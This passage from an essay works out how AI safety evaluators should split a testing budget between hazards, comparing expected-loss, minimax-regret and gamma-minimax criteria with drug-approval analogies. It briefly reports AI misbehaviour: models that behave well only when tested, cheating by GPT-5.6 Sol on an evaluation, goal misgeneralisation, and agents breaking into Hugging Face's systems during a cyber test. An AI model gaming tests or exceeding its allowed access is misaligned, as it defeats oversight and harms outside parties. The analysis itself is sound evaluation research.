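Moving a little money from B to A lowers the first term and raises the second, each in proportion to its size. The sum is therefore smallest when the two terms are equal. This gives 2*a* = 10 + ln 2, so the evaluator spends 5.35 units on A and 4.65 on B.

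An evaluator using minimax regret leaves out the priors and looks at the larger of 1,000e^(−*a*) and 10e^(−(10 − *a*)). That maximum is also smallest when the two are equal, so 2*a* = 10 + ln 100, and the split is 7.30/2.70. Minimax loss gives the same split, because the right decision never loses anything in this example, so every loss is also a regret. (If the evaluator measured regret against the best split instead of the best decision, as Gan does for safety research, the answer would be 7.27/2.73.)

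An evaluator who fixes error rates in advance might cap the miss rate at the same level for both hazards. With ten units, the evaluator can meet a cap of 0.67% by spending five on each hazard.

| Criterion | Units on A / B | Miss rate for A / B | Expected loss | Worst loss from a single hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise expected loss | 5.35 / 4.65 | 0.48% / 0.95% | 0.095 | 4.76 |
| Minimax loss or regret | 7.30 / 2.70 | 0.067% / 6.7% | 0.344 | 0.67 |
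| Equal miss rates | 5 / 5 | 0.67% / 0.67% | 0.101 | 6.74 |

The minimax split has a seventh of the worst loss of the split that minimises expected loss, but its expected loss is 3.6 times as high. Almost all of that expected loss comes from B, which half of all systems have and which the evaluator now misses 6.7% of the time. Equal miss rates do nearly as well as the best split on expected loss, but only because cost multiplied by prior happens to be close for the two dangers, at 10 for A and 5 for B.

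### Severity moves the split slowly

If a miss of A costs *R* times as much as a miss of B, and A is *P* times as probable as B, minimising expected loss puts

*a* = (10 + ln(*R* × *P*)) / 2

units on A. The minimax formula is the same without *P*. Making A ten times as costly therefore moves only half of ln 10, or 1.15 units, under either criterion.

| Cost of missing A relative to B | Units on A, expected loss | Units on A, minimax |
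|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.35 | 7.30 |
| 1,000 | 6.50 | 8.45 |
| 10,000 | 7.65 | 9.61 |
| 100,000 | 8.80 | 10 |

If one person thinks a catastrophe is a hundred times as bad as a fraud and another thinks it is a thousand times as bad, they would therefore spend about a ninth of the budget differently.

Qian (2026), in *Removable Defects*, derives a similar relation for AI systems that must recognise and pass on tasks outside their competence. To survive fatal mistakes that each carry a loss of *L*, such a system needs a miss rate proportional to 1/*L*, and the resources needed to run a detector that good grow only with about the logarithm of *L*. But Qian also finds that the number of labelled fatal cases needed to certify the detector grows in proportion to *L*. The two-hazard problem has the same gap between achieving a low miss rate and proving it. About seven units of budget reduce the miss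 rate for A to 0.067%, but to show this with 95% confidence, the test would have to flag about 4,400 dangerous systems without missing any.

### When spending works more slowly

The logarithm appears because each unit of budget removes the same fraction of the remaining misses. *Minimax-Regret Sample Selection in Randomized Experiments* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) studies a problem where extra spending brings slower improvement. Researchers have a fixed number of places in a medical trial and must decide how many to give to each group of patients. They then choose a treatment for each group, aiming to minimize the worst-case regret for the population as a whole.

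In this model, a group's largest regret is inversely proportional to the square root of its number of participants, because the worst case is always an effect small enough for the trial to get its sign wrong fairly often. If the groups are equally noisy, the best sample size for each is proportional to its share of the population raised to the 2/3 power, so a group eight times as large gets four times as many participants. Smaller groups get more than their proportional share because extra participants help most where there are few.

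How the budget should be divided depends on the decision the trial serves. Hu, Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with data from a COVID-19 vaccine trial. They divide about 9,320 places between adults under 65 and those aged 65 and over, giving the younger group 83% of the weight.

| Aim | Under 65 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Separate decisions, smallest total regret | 6,100 | 3,218 |
| One decision for everyone | 7,734 | 1,584 |
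| Separate decisions, smallest regret in the worse-off group | 2,068 | 7,250 |

For a single decision, the sample should mirror the population. To minimise regret in the worse-off group, each group's sample should be proportional to its noise variance, so equally noisy groups would get equal samples. Under the infection and side-effect rates that the real trial reported, the first allocation did better than the proportional one in one scenario and slightly worse in another, where side effects counted for more. Both comparisons assume separate decisions.

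An evaluator could apply the 2/3 rule to hazards by replacing the group's size with the cost of a miss. A cost ratio of 100 then gives a spending ratio of about 21.5, so A gets 9.56 of the ten units instead of the 7.30 it gets under the logarithmic rule. The logarithmic rule suits repeated, independent tests for a danger of known size. The 2/3 rule is more accurate for human-uplift trials, where the effect may lie anywhere around the level that would justify a hold. Evaluators should therefore estimate how quickly misses fall with spending before they argue about severity.

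### A weak test for the worse hazard

Suppose the test for A gets worse, so that each unit multiplies the miss rate by e^(−0.2), or about 0.82. A unit now removes 18% of the remaining misses instead of 63%. The test for B stays the same.

| Criterion | Units on A / B | Expected loss | Worst loss from a single hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise expected loss | 7.57 / 2.43 | 2.64 | 220 |
| Minimax loss or regret | 10 / 0 | 6.35 | 135 |
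| Equal miss rates | 8.33 / 1.67 | 2.83 | 189 |

An evaluator minimising expected loss gives A more money than before, because so many misses of A remain, but keeps enough for B to catch 91% of the systems that have it. An evaluator using minimax regret leaves B untested. Even with all ten units spent on A, the expected loss from a system that has A is 1,000 × e^(−2), or about 135, while the loss from leaving B untested is at most 10, so moving anything to B would raise the worst loss. B gets nothing under minimax regret whenever a unit removes less than about 37% of A's remaining misses.

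The contrast grows as the test gets worse. If each unit removed only 0.1% of the remaining misses, ten units would lower the worst loss from 1,000 to 990. The minimax evaluator would still spend all ten on A, while the expected-loss evaluator would cut A's share to 3.78.

A small blind spot in a good test has the same effect. If the original test for A can never detect 1% of the systems that have the hazard, the worst loss from A cannot fall below 10, which is the loss from B if it is untested. The minimax evaluator therefore spends the whole budget on A again. The expected-loss split barely changes, from 5.35 to 5.34. Every real test probably has a blind spot of some size, so an evaluator who wants to use minimax regret across hazards of very different severity should expect this result often. In practice, such an evaluator should also consider whether to deploy the system at all, which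 the example leaves out because its deployment rule is fixed.

### Whether priors for rare catastrophes should steer money

With the original test restored, suppose A's prior is 0.01% instead of 1%. Minimising expected loss now gives a split of 3.04/6.96, while the minimax evaluator still spends 7.30 units on A. The two evaluators agree about the costs and the tests but disagree about whether a prior like 0.01% should affect the budget at all.

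In *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality*, the blogger harrymayne1 proposes measuring how often a dangerous behaviour would emerge, combining that with its impact, and directing safety resources based on the result. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' safety policies, credits NVIDIA for ranking hazards by severity, likelihood and controllability. It gives NVIDIA only half marks for this, and recommends that the company publish the scores with reasons.

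If A's probability really is 0.01%, the minimax split, which leaves out the prior, has an expected loss of 0.337, about 35 times that of the best split. As in the one-test example, a minimax evaluator still acts as though they had a prior. Lim and Park (2026) show in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* that a minimax rule minimises expected loss under a "least favourable" prior, if one exists. In the original example this prior makes A and B equally probable, and with the weak test it makes A certain. Lim and Park suggest asking whether it would be reasonable to act on such a prior once the results are in. An evaluator who finds a 50% chance of A absurd therefore has a reason to doubt the 7.30.

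Opponents reply that nobody knows the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI regulators often face uncertainty rather than measurable risk, because they are unsure what the effects will be and how likely they are. Qian focuses on the detector's miss rate instead of relying on estimated frequencies of fatal events, because history is a poor guide to them. Making each miss rate inversely proportional to the loss from a miss gives exactly the minimax split in the two-hazard problem.

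Rare dangers are also easy to neglect by accident. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows this in AI training. A simulated mouse trained in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in one corner may learn to go to the corner and ignore the cheese. The paper proves that a mouse with the wrong goal can still come close to the best average score if mazes with the cheese elsewhere are rare enough. Minimax regret rules this out, because an adversary can keep choosing the mazes where the mouse fails. In the paper's experiments, regret-based training methods were more robust than ordinary training but still sometimes produced the wrong goal.

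Something similar could happen to a testing budget. With A's prior at 0.01%, an evaluator who spends all ten units on B has an expected loss of 0.100, compared with 0.010 for the best split. An evaluator who accepts any expected loss within 0.1 of the minimum could therefore leave A untested. But the theorem concerns approximate optimisation, and an evaluator who found the exact minimum would still spend three units on A.

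Test results correct a bad prior more easily for a common danger than for a rare one. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury also ran their adaptive method without its predictions for untried scenarios. With 50 trials, the version with predictions found about 5% more impact-weighted failures, but from 150 trials on, the two were statistically indistinguishable because test results had replaced the predictions. For a behaviour that appears once in ten thousand runs, however, a whole budget of clean runs may barely change the starting estimate, so an error in that estimate affects every later allocation.

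How much such an error matters can be calculated. If the evaluator's prior for A is wrong by a factor of *F* in either direction, the expected loss in the two-hazard problem is

(√*F* + 1/√*F*) / 2

times the minimum. A tenfold error raises it by 74%, and a hundredfold error multiplies it by five. If the true prior is 1%, an evaluator whose guess is wrong by a factor of less than 50 still has a lower expected loss than one who uses minimax regret. So a rough prior is worth using if it is right to within an order of magnitude or so, and it is hard to defend when experts differ by a factor of ten thousand.

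Guessing 0.01% when the truth is 1% adds 0.39 units to the expected loss, while the opposite mistake adds only 0.04, so an evaluator who is unsure should lean towards the higher figure.

Only the relative probabilities of the hazards affect the split, so it stays the same even if both priors are ten times too high. Gan finds a comparable result for safety research. Lowering the assumed probability of catastrophe from 75% to 5% did not change the condition under which computing for extra safety work should come from capability research rather than from customers. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is overall may still agree on which danger is more likely.

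### Using a range of priors

Gamma-minimax suits evaluators who can defend a range for a probability but not a single number. The evaluator considers the set of priors that seem credible, finds each option's highest expected loss under any of them, and picks the option with the lowest such loss. *Gamma-Minimax Wavelet Shrinkage with Three-Point Priors* (2022) traces the idea to the statistician Herbert Robbins in 1951. A set with one prior gives the same answer as minimising expected loss, and a set of all possible priors gives the minimax answer. Limits on a probability are enough to define the set, as *Adversarial Meta-Learning of Gamma-Minimax Estimators That Leverage Prior Knowledge* (2020) explains, so the evaluator doesn't have to list every prior.

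Suppose the evaluator keeps B's prior at 50% and sets only an upper limit on A's. Expected loss is always highest when A's prior equals that limit, so the evaluator splits the budget as though the limit were A's prior.

| Highest credible prior for A | Units on A / B |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 3.04 / 6.96 |
| 0.1% | 4.20 / 5.80 |
| 1% | 5.35 / 4.65 |
| 10% | 6.50 / 3.50 |
| 50% | 7.30 / 2.70 |

A committee whose members put A between 0.01% and 1% could therefore settle on 5.35/4.65 without agreeing on a best estimate. They would have to agree on the top of the range, which is usually easier, although one member with an extreme view could still shift the whole budget towards A. Qian distrusts frequencies but ends up with a similar method, because the paper's guarantees hold only if fatal tasks stay below a declared limit.

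The members who believe 0.01% might object that this ignores them. *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2024) notes that there are several criteria for a set of priors and that they do not generally agree. The committee could instead calculate how far each split falls short of the best split for each prior in the range, and choose the one with the smallest maximum shortfall. That gives 4.75/5.25, which falls short by at most 0.018 units whichever member is right. The 5.35/4.65 split falls short by up to 0.039, and 3.04/6.96 by up to 0.39. This criterion uses both ends of the range, but its split is still much closer to the cautious end.

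*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2014) proves that if the set of priors is wide enough, a rule that ignores the test result does as well in the worst case as any other. The set is wide enough if, for every probability of danger in it, the evaluator also allows that the result may be unrelated to the danger. Buying the test then has no value under this criterion. The set should therefore express doubt about how common the danger is, while evidence from known dangerous models limits the doubt about the test.

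A plan made with a set of priors can also look wrong halfway through. Lim and Park compare this to a drug regulator that publishes an approval rule and then rejects a drug whose trial met every condition. Reasoning about the worst case, the regulator can reach different decisions before and after seeing the data, which never happens with a single prior. An evaluator who plans to spend the ten units in stages should either commit to the whole plan or use a criterion that avoids this conflict. Lim and Park propose criteria that require beliefs only about which results are likely, not about the underlying danger. An evaluator may well know how often a kind of test has flagged earlier models but have no idea how probable a catastrophe is.

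### What evaluators use now

No published work appears to use minimax regret to choose among AI safety tests. Gan applies it to safety research, Abdel Sadek and colleagues to training, and Hu, Zhu and colleagues to trial participants. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), a review of methods for turning experiments into policy, treats the choice of a research design as a minimax-regret problem. It interprets worst-case regret as the most that a policymaker might have to pay to compensate everyone given the wrong treatment. It also notes that theorists often cannot derive an exact formula for this amount, so they work with upper and lower limits. An exact formula would be even harder to derive for a suite of safety tests with unknown miss rates. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists as unsolved which decision-making approach suits deployment decisions when uncertainty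 is high and many effects are hard to quantify.

Some newer tools divide runs by statistical criteria instead. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) describes a method that runs every prompt a few times, then chooses which of the prompts that haven't failed so far to test further. It ranks them by their early results and by what they share with other prompts, without first estimating each one's probability of failure. Such a ranking can guide repeat runs within one test, but it doesn't account for how serious a failure would be.

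*Optimal stopping*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes optstop, a tool AISI has released that stops testing part of an evaluation when the estimate of the model's performance is precise enough or has stopped changing. On public benchmarks of mathematics, science and writing, it saved between 57% and 97% of the planned runs without affecting the scores. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, the tool requires more data before stopping, because a single rare success may be what the evaluator is looking for. This safeguard depends only on how rare success is. If an evaluator used the same settings for hazards A and B, and the model rarely succeeded at either, the tool would treat them alike, even though missing A is a hundred times as bad as missing B. The evaluator would have to account for that difference by requiring more precision for A.

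## What a miss and a false alarm cost, and to whom

The hundredfold gap in cost between hazards A and B was invented, like every other cost in the examples so far. A real evaluator needs real costs under every criterion except a simple cap on error rates, and even a cap implies a loss ratio.

### What goes into each cost

If a false alarm leads a developer to delay a system, users go without its benefits and the developer loses revenue. If the developer instead releases the system with extra safeguards, those cost money and get in the way of legitimate work. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes filters that monitor conversations with Claude Opus 4 and block help with biological weapons. Anthropic expected the filters to require moderately more computing and accepted that they would sometimes block harmless content.

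A false alarm can also leave people more exposed to the kind of harm it was meant to prevent. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the extra safety checks on a model with strong hacking abilities may slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity. If an unnecessary hold delays defenders in fixing vulnerabilities, the resulting break-ins are part of the harm caused by the false alarm. False alarms also do harm later, when people ignore a warning because earlier ones were false.

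The length of a hold matters too. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of research on the American drug regulator, separates studies of how fast the FDA reviews drugs from studies of whether it approves them, and cautions that findings about one may not apply to the other. An evaluator should likewise estimate the harm from a two-week delay separately from the harm from a cancelled release, although both are holds.

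The cost of a miss includes the direct harm, the repairs, and the lawsuits and lost trust that follow. It depends heavily on whether anyone can stop the harm once it has begun. Suppose a dangerous system causes harm at a steady 100 units a year and would run for a year without monitoring. If monitoring lets the developer withdraw it after a month, the miss costs about 8 units instead of 100. With a false alarm still costing 1 unit, an evaluator without a test would then deploy if the prior probability of danger were below about 11%, instead of about 1%. But the developer can't withdraw a model whose weights it has published, and withdrawing a model doesn't recall a virus already released. Monitoring therefore lowers the cost of a miss much more for fraud than for biological weapons.

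### Whose costs count

The developer and the public rarely split the cost of a miss in the same proportions as the cost of a false alarm. Suppose the developer in the one-test example bears 10 of the 100 units a miss costs, through lawsuits and lost customers, and 0.8 of the 1 unit a false alarm costs, through lost revenue. Everyone else bears the rest. The next table uses the original test and a prior of 5%.

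| | Cost of a miss | Cost of a false alarm | L | Best choice without the test | Best choice after a clean result | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Developer** | 10 | 0.8 | 12.5 | Deploy | Deploy | 0.40 |
| **Everyone else** | 90 | 0.2 | 450 | Hold | Hold | 0 |
| **Society as a whole** | 100 | 1 | 100 | Hold | Deploy | 0.605 |

The parties agree about the test and the prior, but the developer would release the system untested, while everyone else would hold it even after a clean result. L times the prior odds is about 0.66 for the developer, who therefore gains more from reducing false alarms, and about 5.3 for society as a whole, which gains more from reducing misses. A developer that pays for its own tests could therefore honestly minimise its expected loss by spending the budget on reducing false alarms, even though reducing misses would benefit society more.

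Liability can narrow this gap. If the developer had to bear 80 of the 100 units, its L would rise to 100, the same as society's. But liability works only for harms the developer can pay for, which probably excludes the worst ones.

While taking a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The break-in shows how outsiders can be harmed, although it happened during testing and not after a release. It also disrupted OpenAI's own work. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, and Fortune (2026) reports that it deactivated one of the models involved.

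A company can be more cautious than the people its product affects. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) note in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* that patients dying of pancreatic cancer may worry less about a new drug's side effects than its manufacturer does, because its shareholders would pay for wrongful-death lawsuits.

### Whether evaluators can leave the weighing to others

If the costs depend on who is asked, evaluators might prefer to report results and let someone else weigh the costs. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether scientists can do this. The problem is called inductive risk, which Heather Douglas defined in 2000 as the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a scientific hypothesis.

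Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist has to decide how much evidence is enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Value judgements are therefore part of science. Douglas applied the argument to animal tests of dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals. If the tests produce too many false positives, dioxins will look more harmful than they are and governments will regulate them too strictly. Too many false negatives will have the opposite effect.

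Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists can report how probable a hypothesis is, instead of accepting or rejecting it, and let the decision-maker weigh the costs. This would work well for reporting the result in the one-test example. At a prior of 5%, the odds of danger are 1 to 2 after a flag and 1 to 342 after a clean result. Anyone whose L is between 2 and 342 should follow the test, so a developer with an L of 12.5 and a regulator with an L of 100 could act on the same report without agreeing on L.

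Rudner anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that this probability is correct. Douglas argued that value judgements enter even earlier, when researchers gather and classify their evidence. For example, METR's choice of how to treat cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol would affect any probability calculated from its measurement.

Jeffrey's reply helps least when an evaluator is setting a budget. The evaluator has no results to report yet, but must still choose between a test for virus-making and a test for fraud. Somebody has to supply the costs of misses and false alarms for that choice, even if the evaluator plans to report only probabilities later.

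*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) explains that economists compare policies with a social welfare function, which scores outcomes according to society's values. Paul Samuelson wrote in 1947 that an economist can properly study what follows from a value judgement without sharing it. An evaluator could likewise take L from a legislature or regulator and work out which tests to buy.

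Manski mainly criticizes philosophers for assuming, as Rudner did, that scientists must accept one hypothesis and reject the others. A decision-maker can instead keep every hypothesis that fits the evidence and credible assumptions, and choose an action that does reasonably well under all of them. One way to choose is minimax regret, which weights each error by the loss it causes.

This answers Rudner's claim that scientists have to accept hypotheses, but it doesn't remove the value judgement. In the one-test example, the regret of 5 units for deploying after a clean result is 0.05 × 100, and someone had to choose the 100. Manski acknowledges that in practice economists justify their welfare functions by combining guesses about society's values, studies of what people prefer and mathematical convenience. An evaluator who does the same should show how the choice of tests changes with L.

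### Drug approval, where researchers calculated the ratio

Montazerhodjat and Lo's 2015 working paper calculated the two costs from health data. Its type I error is approving an ineffective drug with side effects, which corresponds to a miss. Its type II error is rejecting an effective drug, which corresponds to a false alarm. American regulators conventionally limit the type I error to 2.5%, whatever the disease. The paper calculates the best limit as follows:

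1. The severity of a disease is the number of deaths plus the years that patients live with disability (weighted by how disabling the condition is), divided by the number of people who have the disease or die of it. The scale runs from 0 to 1, and the data come from a 2010 study of disease in the United States.
2. The cost of rejecting an effective drug is the disease's severity for each patient. The cost of approving an ineffective one is 0.07 for each patient, which comes from applying the same formula to the harm caused by medical treatment.
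3. A larger trial gives more patients an ineffective drug if the drug doesn't work, and delays the drug for everyone if it does.
4. The drug has a 50% prior chance of working. The calculation then finds the trial size and approval threshold with the lowest expected cost.

The next table gives some of the results, with L calculated as 0.07 divided by the severity.

| Disease | Severity | L | Best rate of approving ineffective drugs | Patients in each group |
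|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 0.10 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 0.14 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 0.26 | 8.1% | 1,633 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.4 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.4 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

For pancreatic cancer, rejecting a drug that works is about ten times as bad as approving one that doesn't, so the regulator should accept far more ineffective drugs than it does. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly on average, the regulator should be stricter than the convention. The published version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), puts the acceptable chance of approving an ineffective drug at 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

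The strict 1.2% rate for prostate cancer results mostly from the trial's size. L is only 1.4, but the best trial has 2,414 patients in each group, compared with 1,345 in a conventional trial with 90% power. The extra patients reduce both errors, and the rate of rejecting effective drugs falls to 1.8%. An evaluator who saw only the 1.2% could easily conclude that the researchers considered approving a useless drug much worse than rejecting a good one.

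Montazerhodjat and Lo also calculated what kind of disease would make the conventional limit of 2.5%, with 85% to 95% power, the best choice. It would have a severity of 0.02 to 0.04 and roughly 15,000 to 25,000 patients. Only one of the 25 deadly diseases they studied has a severity as low as 0.04, and it affects almost ten million people.

These results depend heavily on the assumed prior of 50%. If only one candidate drug in ten worked and the pancreatic cancer trial stayed the same size, the best rate of approving ineffective drugs would fall from 27.9% to about 8.5%. The cost of side effects is also assumed to be the same for every disease, although a regulator could instead use results from a drug's earlier trials. Companies' behaviour may matter more than the exact ratio. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) models companies that choose which drugs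 to submit, and its recommended error rate hardly depends on L.

According to *Optimising the Trade-Off Between Type I and Type II Errors* (2024), the idea of weighting the two types of error in clinical trials is more than 60 years old, but drug developers had hardly used it until recently. AI evaluators have less data than medical researchers. They could use past cases to estimate the damage from common harms such as fraud, but there are no such records for a virus made with AI help, so they would have to rely on scenarios and expert judgement.

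### What AI companies' precautions imply

AI companies have not published loss ratios, but some of their decisions depend on them. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of protections against misuse and theft of the model. Its policy requires these protections for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 could do this, but it could not rule it out, and the model had done clearly better than its predecessor on some related tests.

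Anthropic said in its announcement that acting early had let it practise with the protections before it needed them, and that it might remove them if further tests showed they were unnecessary. The practice and the option to remove the protections both reduce the cost of a false alarm.

OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, a model that can use a web browser and run code. The *ChatGPT agent system card* rates the model "High" for biological and chemical risk, but says the company lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. The rating brought extra safeguards, including refusals and expert review of suspicious requests. An OpenAI employee quoted by Fortune (2025) thought releasing the model without such measures would have been "deeply irresponsible". NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised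 the decision in *Risky Business* as a model for other developers. OpenAI later gave GPT-5's reasoning model the same rating for the same reason.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model then in development. That level covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Twenty-five days later, after more tests, it concluded that Astra was at the Critical level, so by its own judgement the August warning was not a false alarm.

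None of these decisions cancelled a release, although OpenAI delayed Astra's. The companies mainly added safeguards, which are much cheaper than keeping a model off the market. Suppose releasing a dangerous model without safeguards costs 100 units. Safeguards cost 0.2 units and prevent 90% of the harm, while a full hold costs 5 units and prevents all of it. If the probability of danger is *q*, the expected losses are

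- 100*q* for releasing the model without safeguards,
- 0.2 + 10*q* for releasing it with them, and
- 5 for a full hold.

Adding safeguards is the best choice for any *q* between about 0.2% and 48%. A developer with these costs could therefore sensibly add safeguards on the basis of "we cannot rule it out". Further testing would be worth paying for only if it might move *q* outside that range.

An outsider can't calculate a developer's loss ratio, L, from such a decision. Adding safeguards at a 10% probability of danger implies an L of at least 9 for that step, and at a 1% probability it implies at least 99. The companies announced neither the probability nor the monetary cost of the safeguards. Their announcements also don't show how much they would sacrifice to avoid a miss if that required a full hold.

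The companies may have had other reasons. Anthropic's policy requires the stricter protections unless it has determined that a model is sufficiently far below the threshold, so the company did much of the weighing when it wrote the policy. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the Hugging Face break-in alongside the evidence about Astra, so it is hard to say how much of the slowdown the test results caused. Outsiders also don't see cases in which a company had doubts about a model and chose the lower rating.

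### Exaggerated alarms and ignored warnings

Some people who want more safety work object to overstated test results. The UK AI Security Institute criticised research on scheming (a model's pursuit of hidden aims) for weaknesses such as anecdotal evidence and missing control conditions. harrymayne1 defends the criticism because test results affect where scarce researchers and grants go. If a model misbehaved only because it was following instructions, reporting this as frequent scheming would draw people away from work on other dangers.

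The blogger concedes that "scary demos" probably attract more resources than they misdirect. But much of that money goes toward the danger shown in the demo and is slow to move elsewhere. Poor tests also make it hard to tell whether safety work is succeeding, and funders may stop believing the field.

A false alarm could also cause a large loss by making later flags less credible. Suppose one false alarm makes a regulator ignore 10% of later flags in the one-test example. The miss rate for later systems then rises from 5% to 14.5%. At a prior of 5% and L = 100, this adds about 0.47 units to the expected loss for each later system, after subtracting the losses avoided by ignoring some false alarms. With two later systems, the loss from the original false alarm is about 1.9 units instead of 1, and L falls from 100 to about 52. The 10% is a guess, and nobody seems to have measured this effect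 for AI tests.

The opposite complaint is that people dismiss alarms too easily. If a model answers expert questions about viruses correctly, sceptics can reply that laboratory work takes more than knowledge. If it also solves laboratory problems, they can ask for a trial with novices. Each objection may be reasonable, but a model that does poorly at any stage is usually judged safe, so adding stages raises the miss rate.

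In the one-test example, suppose a flag leads to action only if a second, independent test confirms it. The false-alarm rate falls from 10% to 1%, but the miss rate rises from 5% to almost 10%, and the expected loss at a prior of 5% rises from 0.345 to 0.497. Requiring a third test to agree raises the loss to 0.714, so the evaluator spends more on testing and makes a worse decision. Registering in advance which result will trigger action would prevent this.

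In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht thinks both problems have a common source. When a model does something dangerous under test conditions, worried readers point to the behaviour, and sceptics reply that the testers prompted it. Developers can also benefit from alarming results, which make their models look powerful. If they then release the models unchanged and no harm follows, sceptics can cite this as a reason to ignore the next warning.

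Leicht was writing when OpenAI's o1 was a recent model and alarming results had little visible effect on releases. The delay to Astra shows that such results can now have a substantial effect, at least when the developer is convinced. Leicht's proposed remedy is still useful. Each set of results would include a clear recommendation, from "don't release" to "release without limits", and a statement of whether the concern is about the current model or later ones. Outsiders could then count how many recommended holds turned out to be unnecessary, and would have less reason to treat every worrying result before a harmless release as a false alarm.

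## When developers or models respond to the test

The calculations so far treat the prior probability of danger and the test's error rates as fixed, but both can change when a developer or model has a reason to pass. A company that expects to pass a lenient test may submit a system it knows is dangerous, which raises the prior. A model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test, which raises the miss rate.

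### Firms that decide whether to apply

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) describes drug companies that know whether their drugs work. A trial costs $10 million, and the regulator approves 80% of effective drugs and 5% of ineffective ones. Approving an ineffective drug corresponds to missing a danger in an AI safety test. The table shows what a company can expect from submitting a drug it knows is ineffective.

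| Profit if approved | Miss rate | Expected profit from submitting |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 5% | −$5 million |
| $1 billion | 5% | $40 million |
| $1 billion | 0.5% | −$5 million |

Companies with ineffective drugs don't apply for approval when it is worth $100 million, so every approved drug works, but they do apply when it is worth $1 billion. If ineffective drugs outnumber effective ones by 20 to 1, 56% of approved drugs are then ineffective, although the trial is as accurate as before. Cutting the miss rate (the share of ineffective drugs that pass the trial) to 0.5% makes applying unprofitable for these companies again.

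*Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information* (Tetenov, 2014) gives the general condition for deterring bad submissions. A company that pays *c* for testing and gains *b* from approval will submit a bad product only if its chance of approval is at least *c*/*b*, so a regulator that keeps the miss rate below *c*/*b* deters every company that knows its product is bad. If a trial costs $10 million and approval brings $1 billion in profit, the miss rate must stay below 1%. *An economic theory of statistical testing* (Tetenov, 2016) puts this limit at around 15% for an average Phase III trial, the large trial that usually comes before approval, so the conventional drug standard is stricter than deterrence alone requires.

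The same condition becomes very demanding when testing costs far less than a release would earn, as it can for AI. Suppose a company needs approval to release a model that it knows is dangerous, and expects to earn $1 billion from it. If testing costs $40,000, like the agent benchmarks in the first section, the miss rate must be below 1 in 25,000 to deter the company. The test in the one-test example, which misses 5% of dangerous systems, would deter it only if the release were worth less than $800,000.

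With the same test, a fine of about $53 million for each failed application would make it unprofitable to submit the dangerous model. A company with a safe model would still apply, because it has a 90% chance of earning the $1 billion. But these calculations hold only if nobody can release a model without approval. Where testing is voluntary, as most outside testing of AI still is, a company can avoid the fine by skipping the test.

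They also assume that the company knows whether its system is dangerous, but AI developers often don't. Tetenov shows that the condition still works for uncertain companies if each further improvement in quality adds no more profit than the last and the test scores follow a distribution such as a bell curve. It can fail when a company has a small chance of a very large profit. In one example, a product has a 90% chance of being harmful and earning nothing, and a 10% chance of being good and earning ten times as much as a neutral product. The company expects to profit from testing it, although approval on those terms does more harm than good on average.

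### How strict a standard should be

In Hossain, Chen and Chen's *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025), companies choose how much evidence to gather as well as whether to apply. The process has four steps:

1. The regulator announces a significance threshold. A product exactly as good as existing ones passes with that probability.
2. Each company compares the revenue from approval with the cost of applying, which has a fixed part and a part that grows with the number of samples.
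3. If it applies, it picks the number of samples that maximises its expected profit. A company with a worse product gathers as few as the rules allow, because more data would make rejection likelier.
4. The regulator approves the products that meet the threshold.

As the threshold tightens, companies with the worst products stop applying first. A company whose product is exactly as good as existing ones would just break even at what Hossain and colleagues call the critical threshold. Gathering more samples wouldn't change its chance of passing, so it gathers the minimum. The critical threshold therefore equals the minimum cost of applying divided by the revenue, which is the same as Tetenov's ratio.

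Below the critical threshold there are no misses, because no company with a worse product applies. These misses are false positives in the paper, whose null hypothesis is that the product is no better than existing ones. Making the test stricter only discourages companies with good products from applying, so the best threshold is never below the critical one, whatever the loss ratio. With a fixed prior, by contrast, a higher L always called for a stricter trigger.

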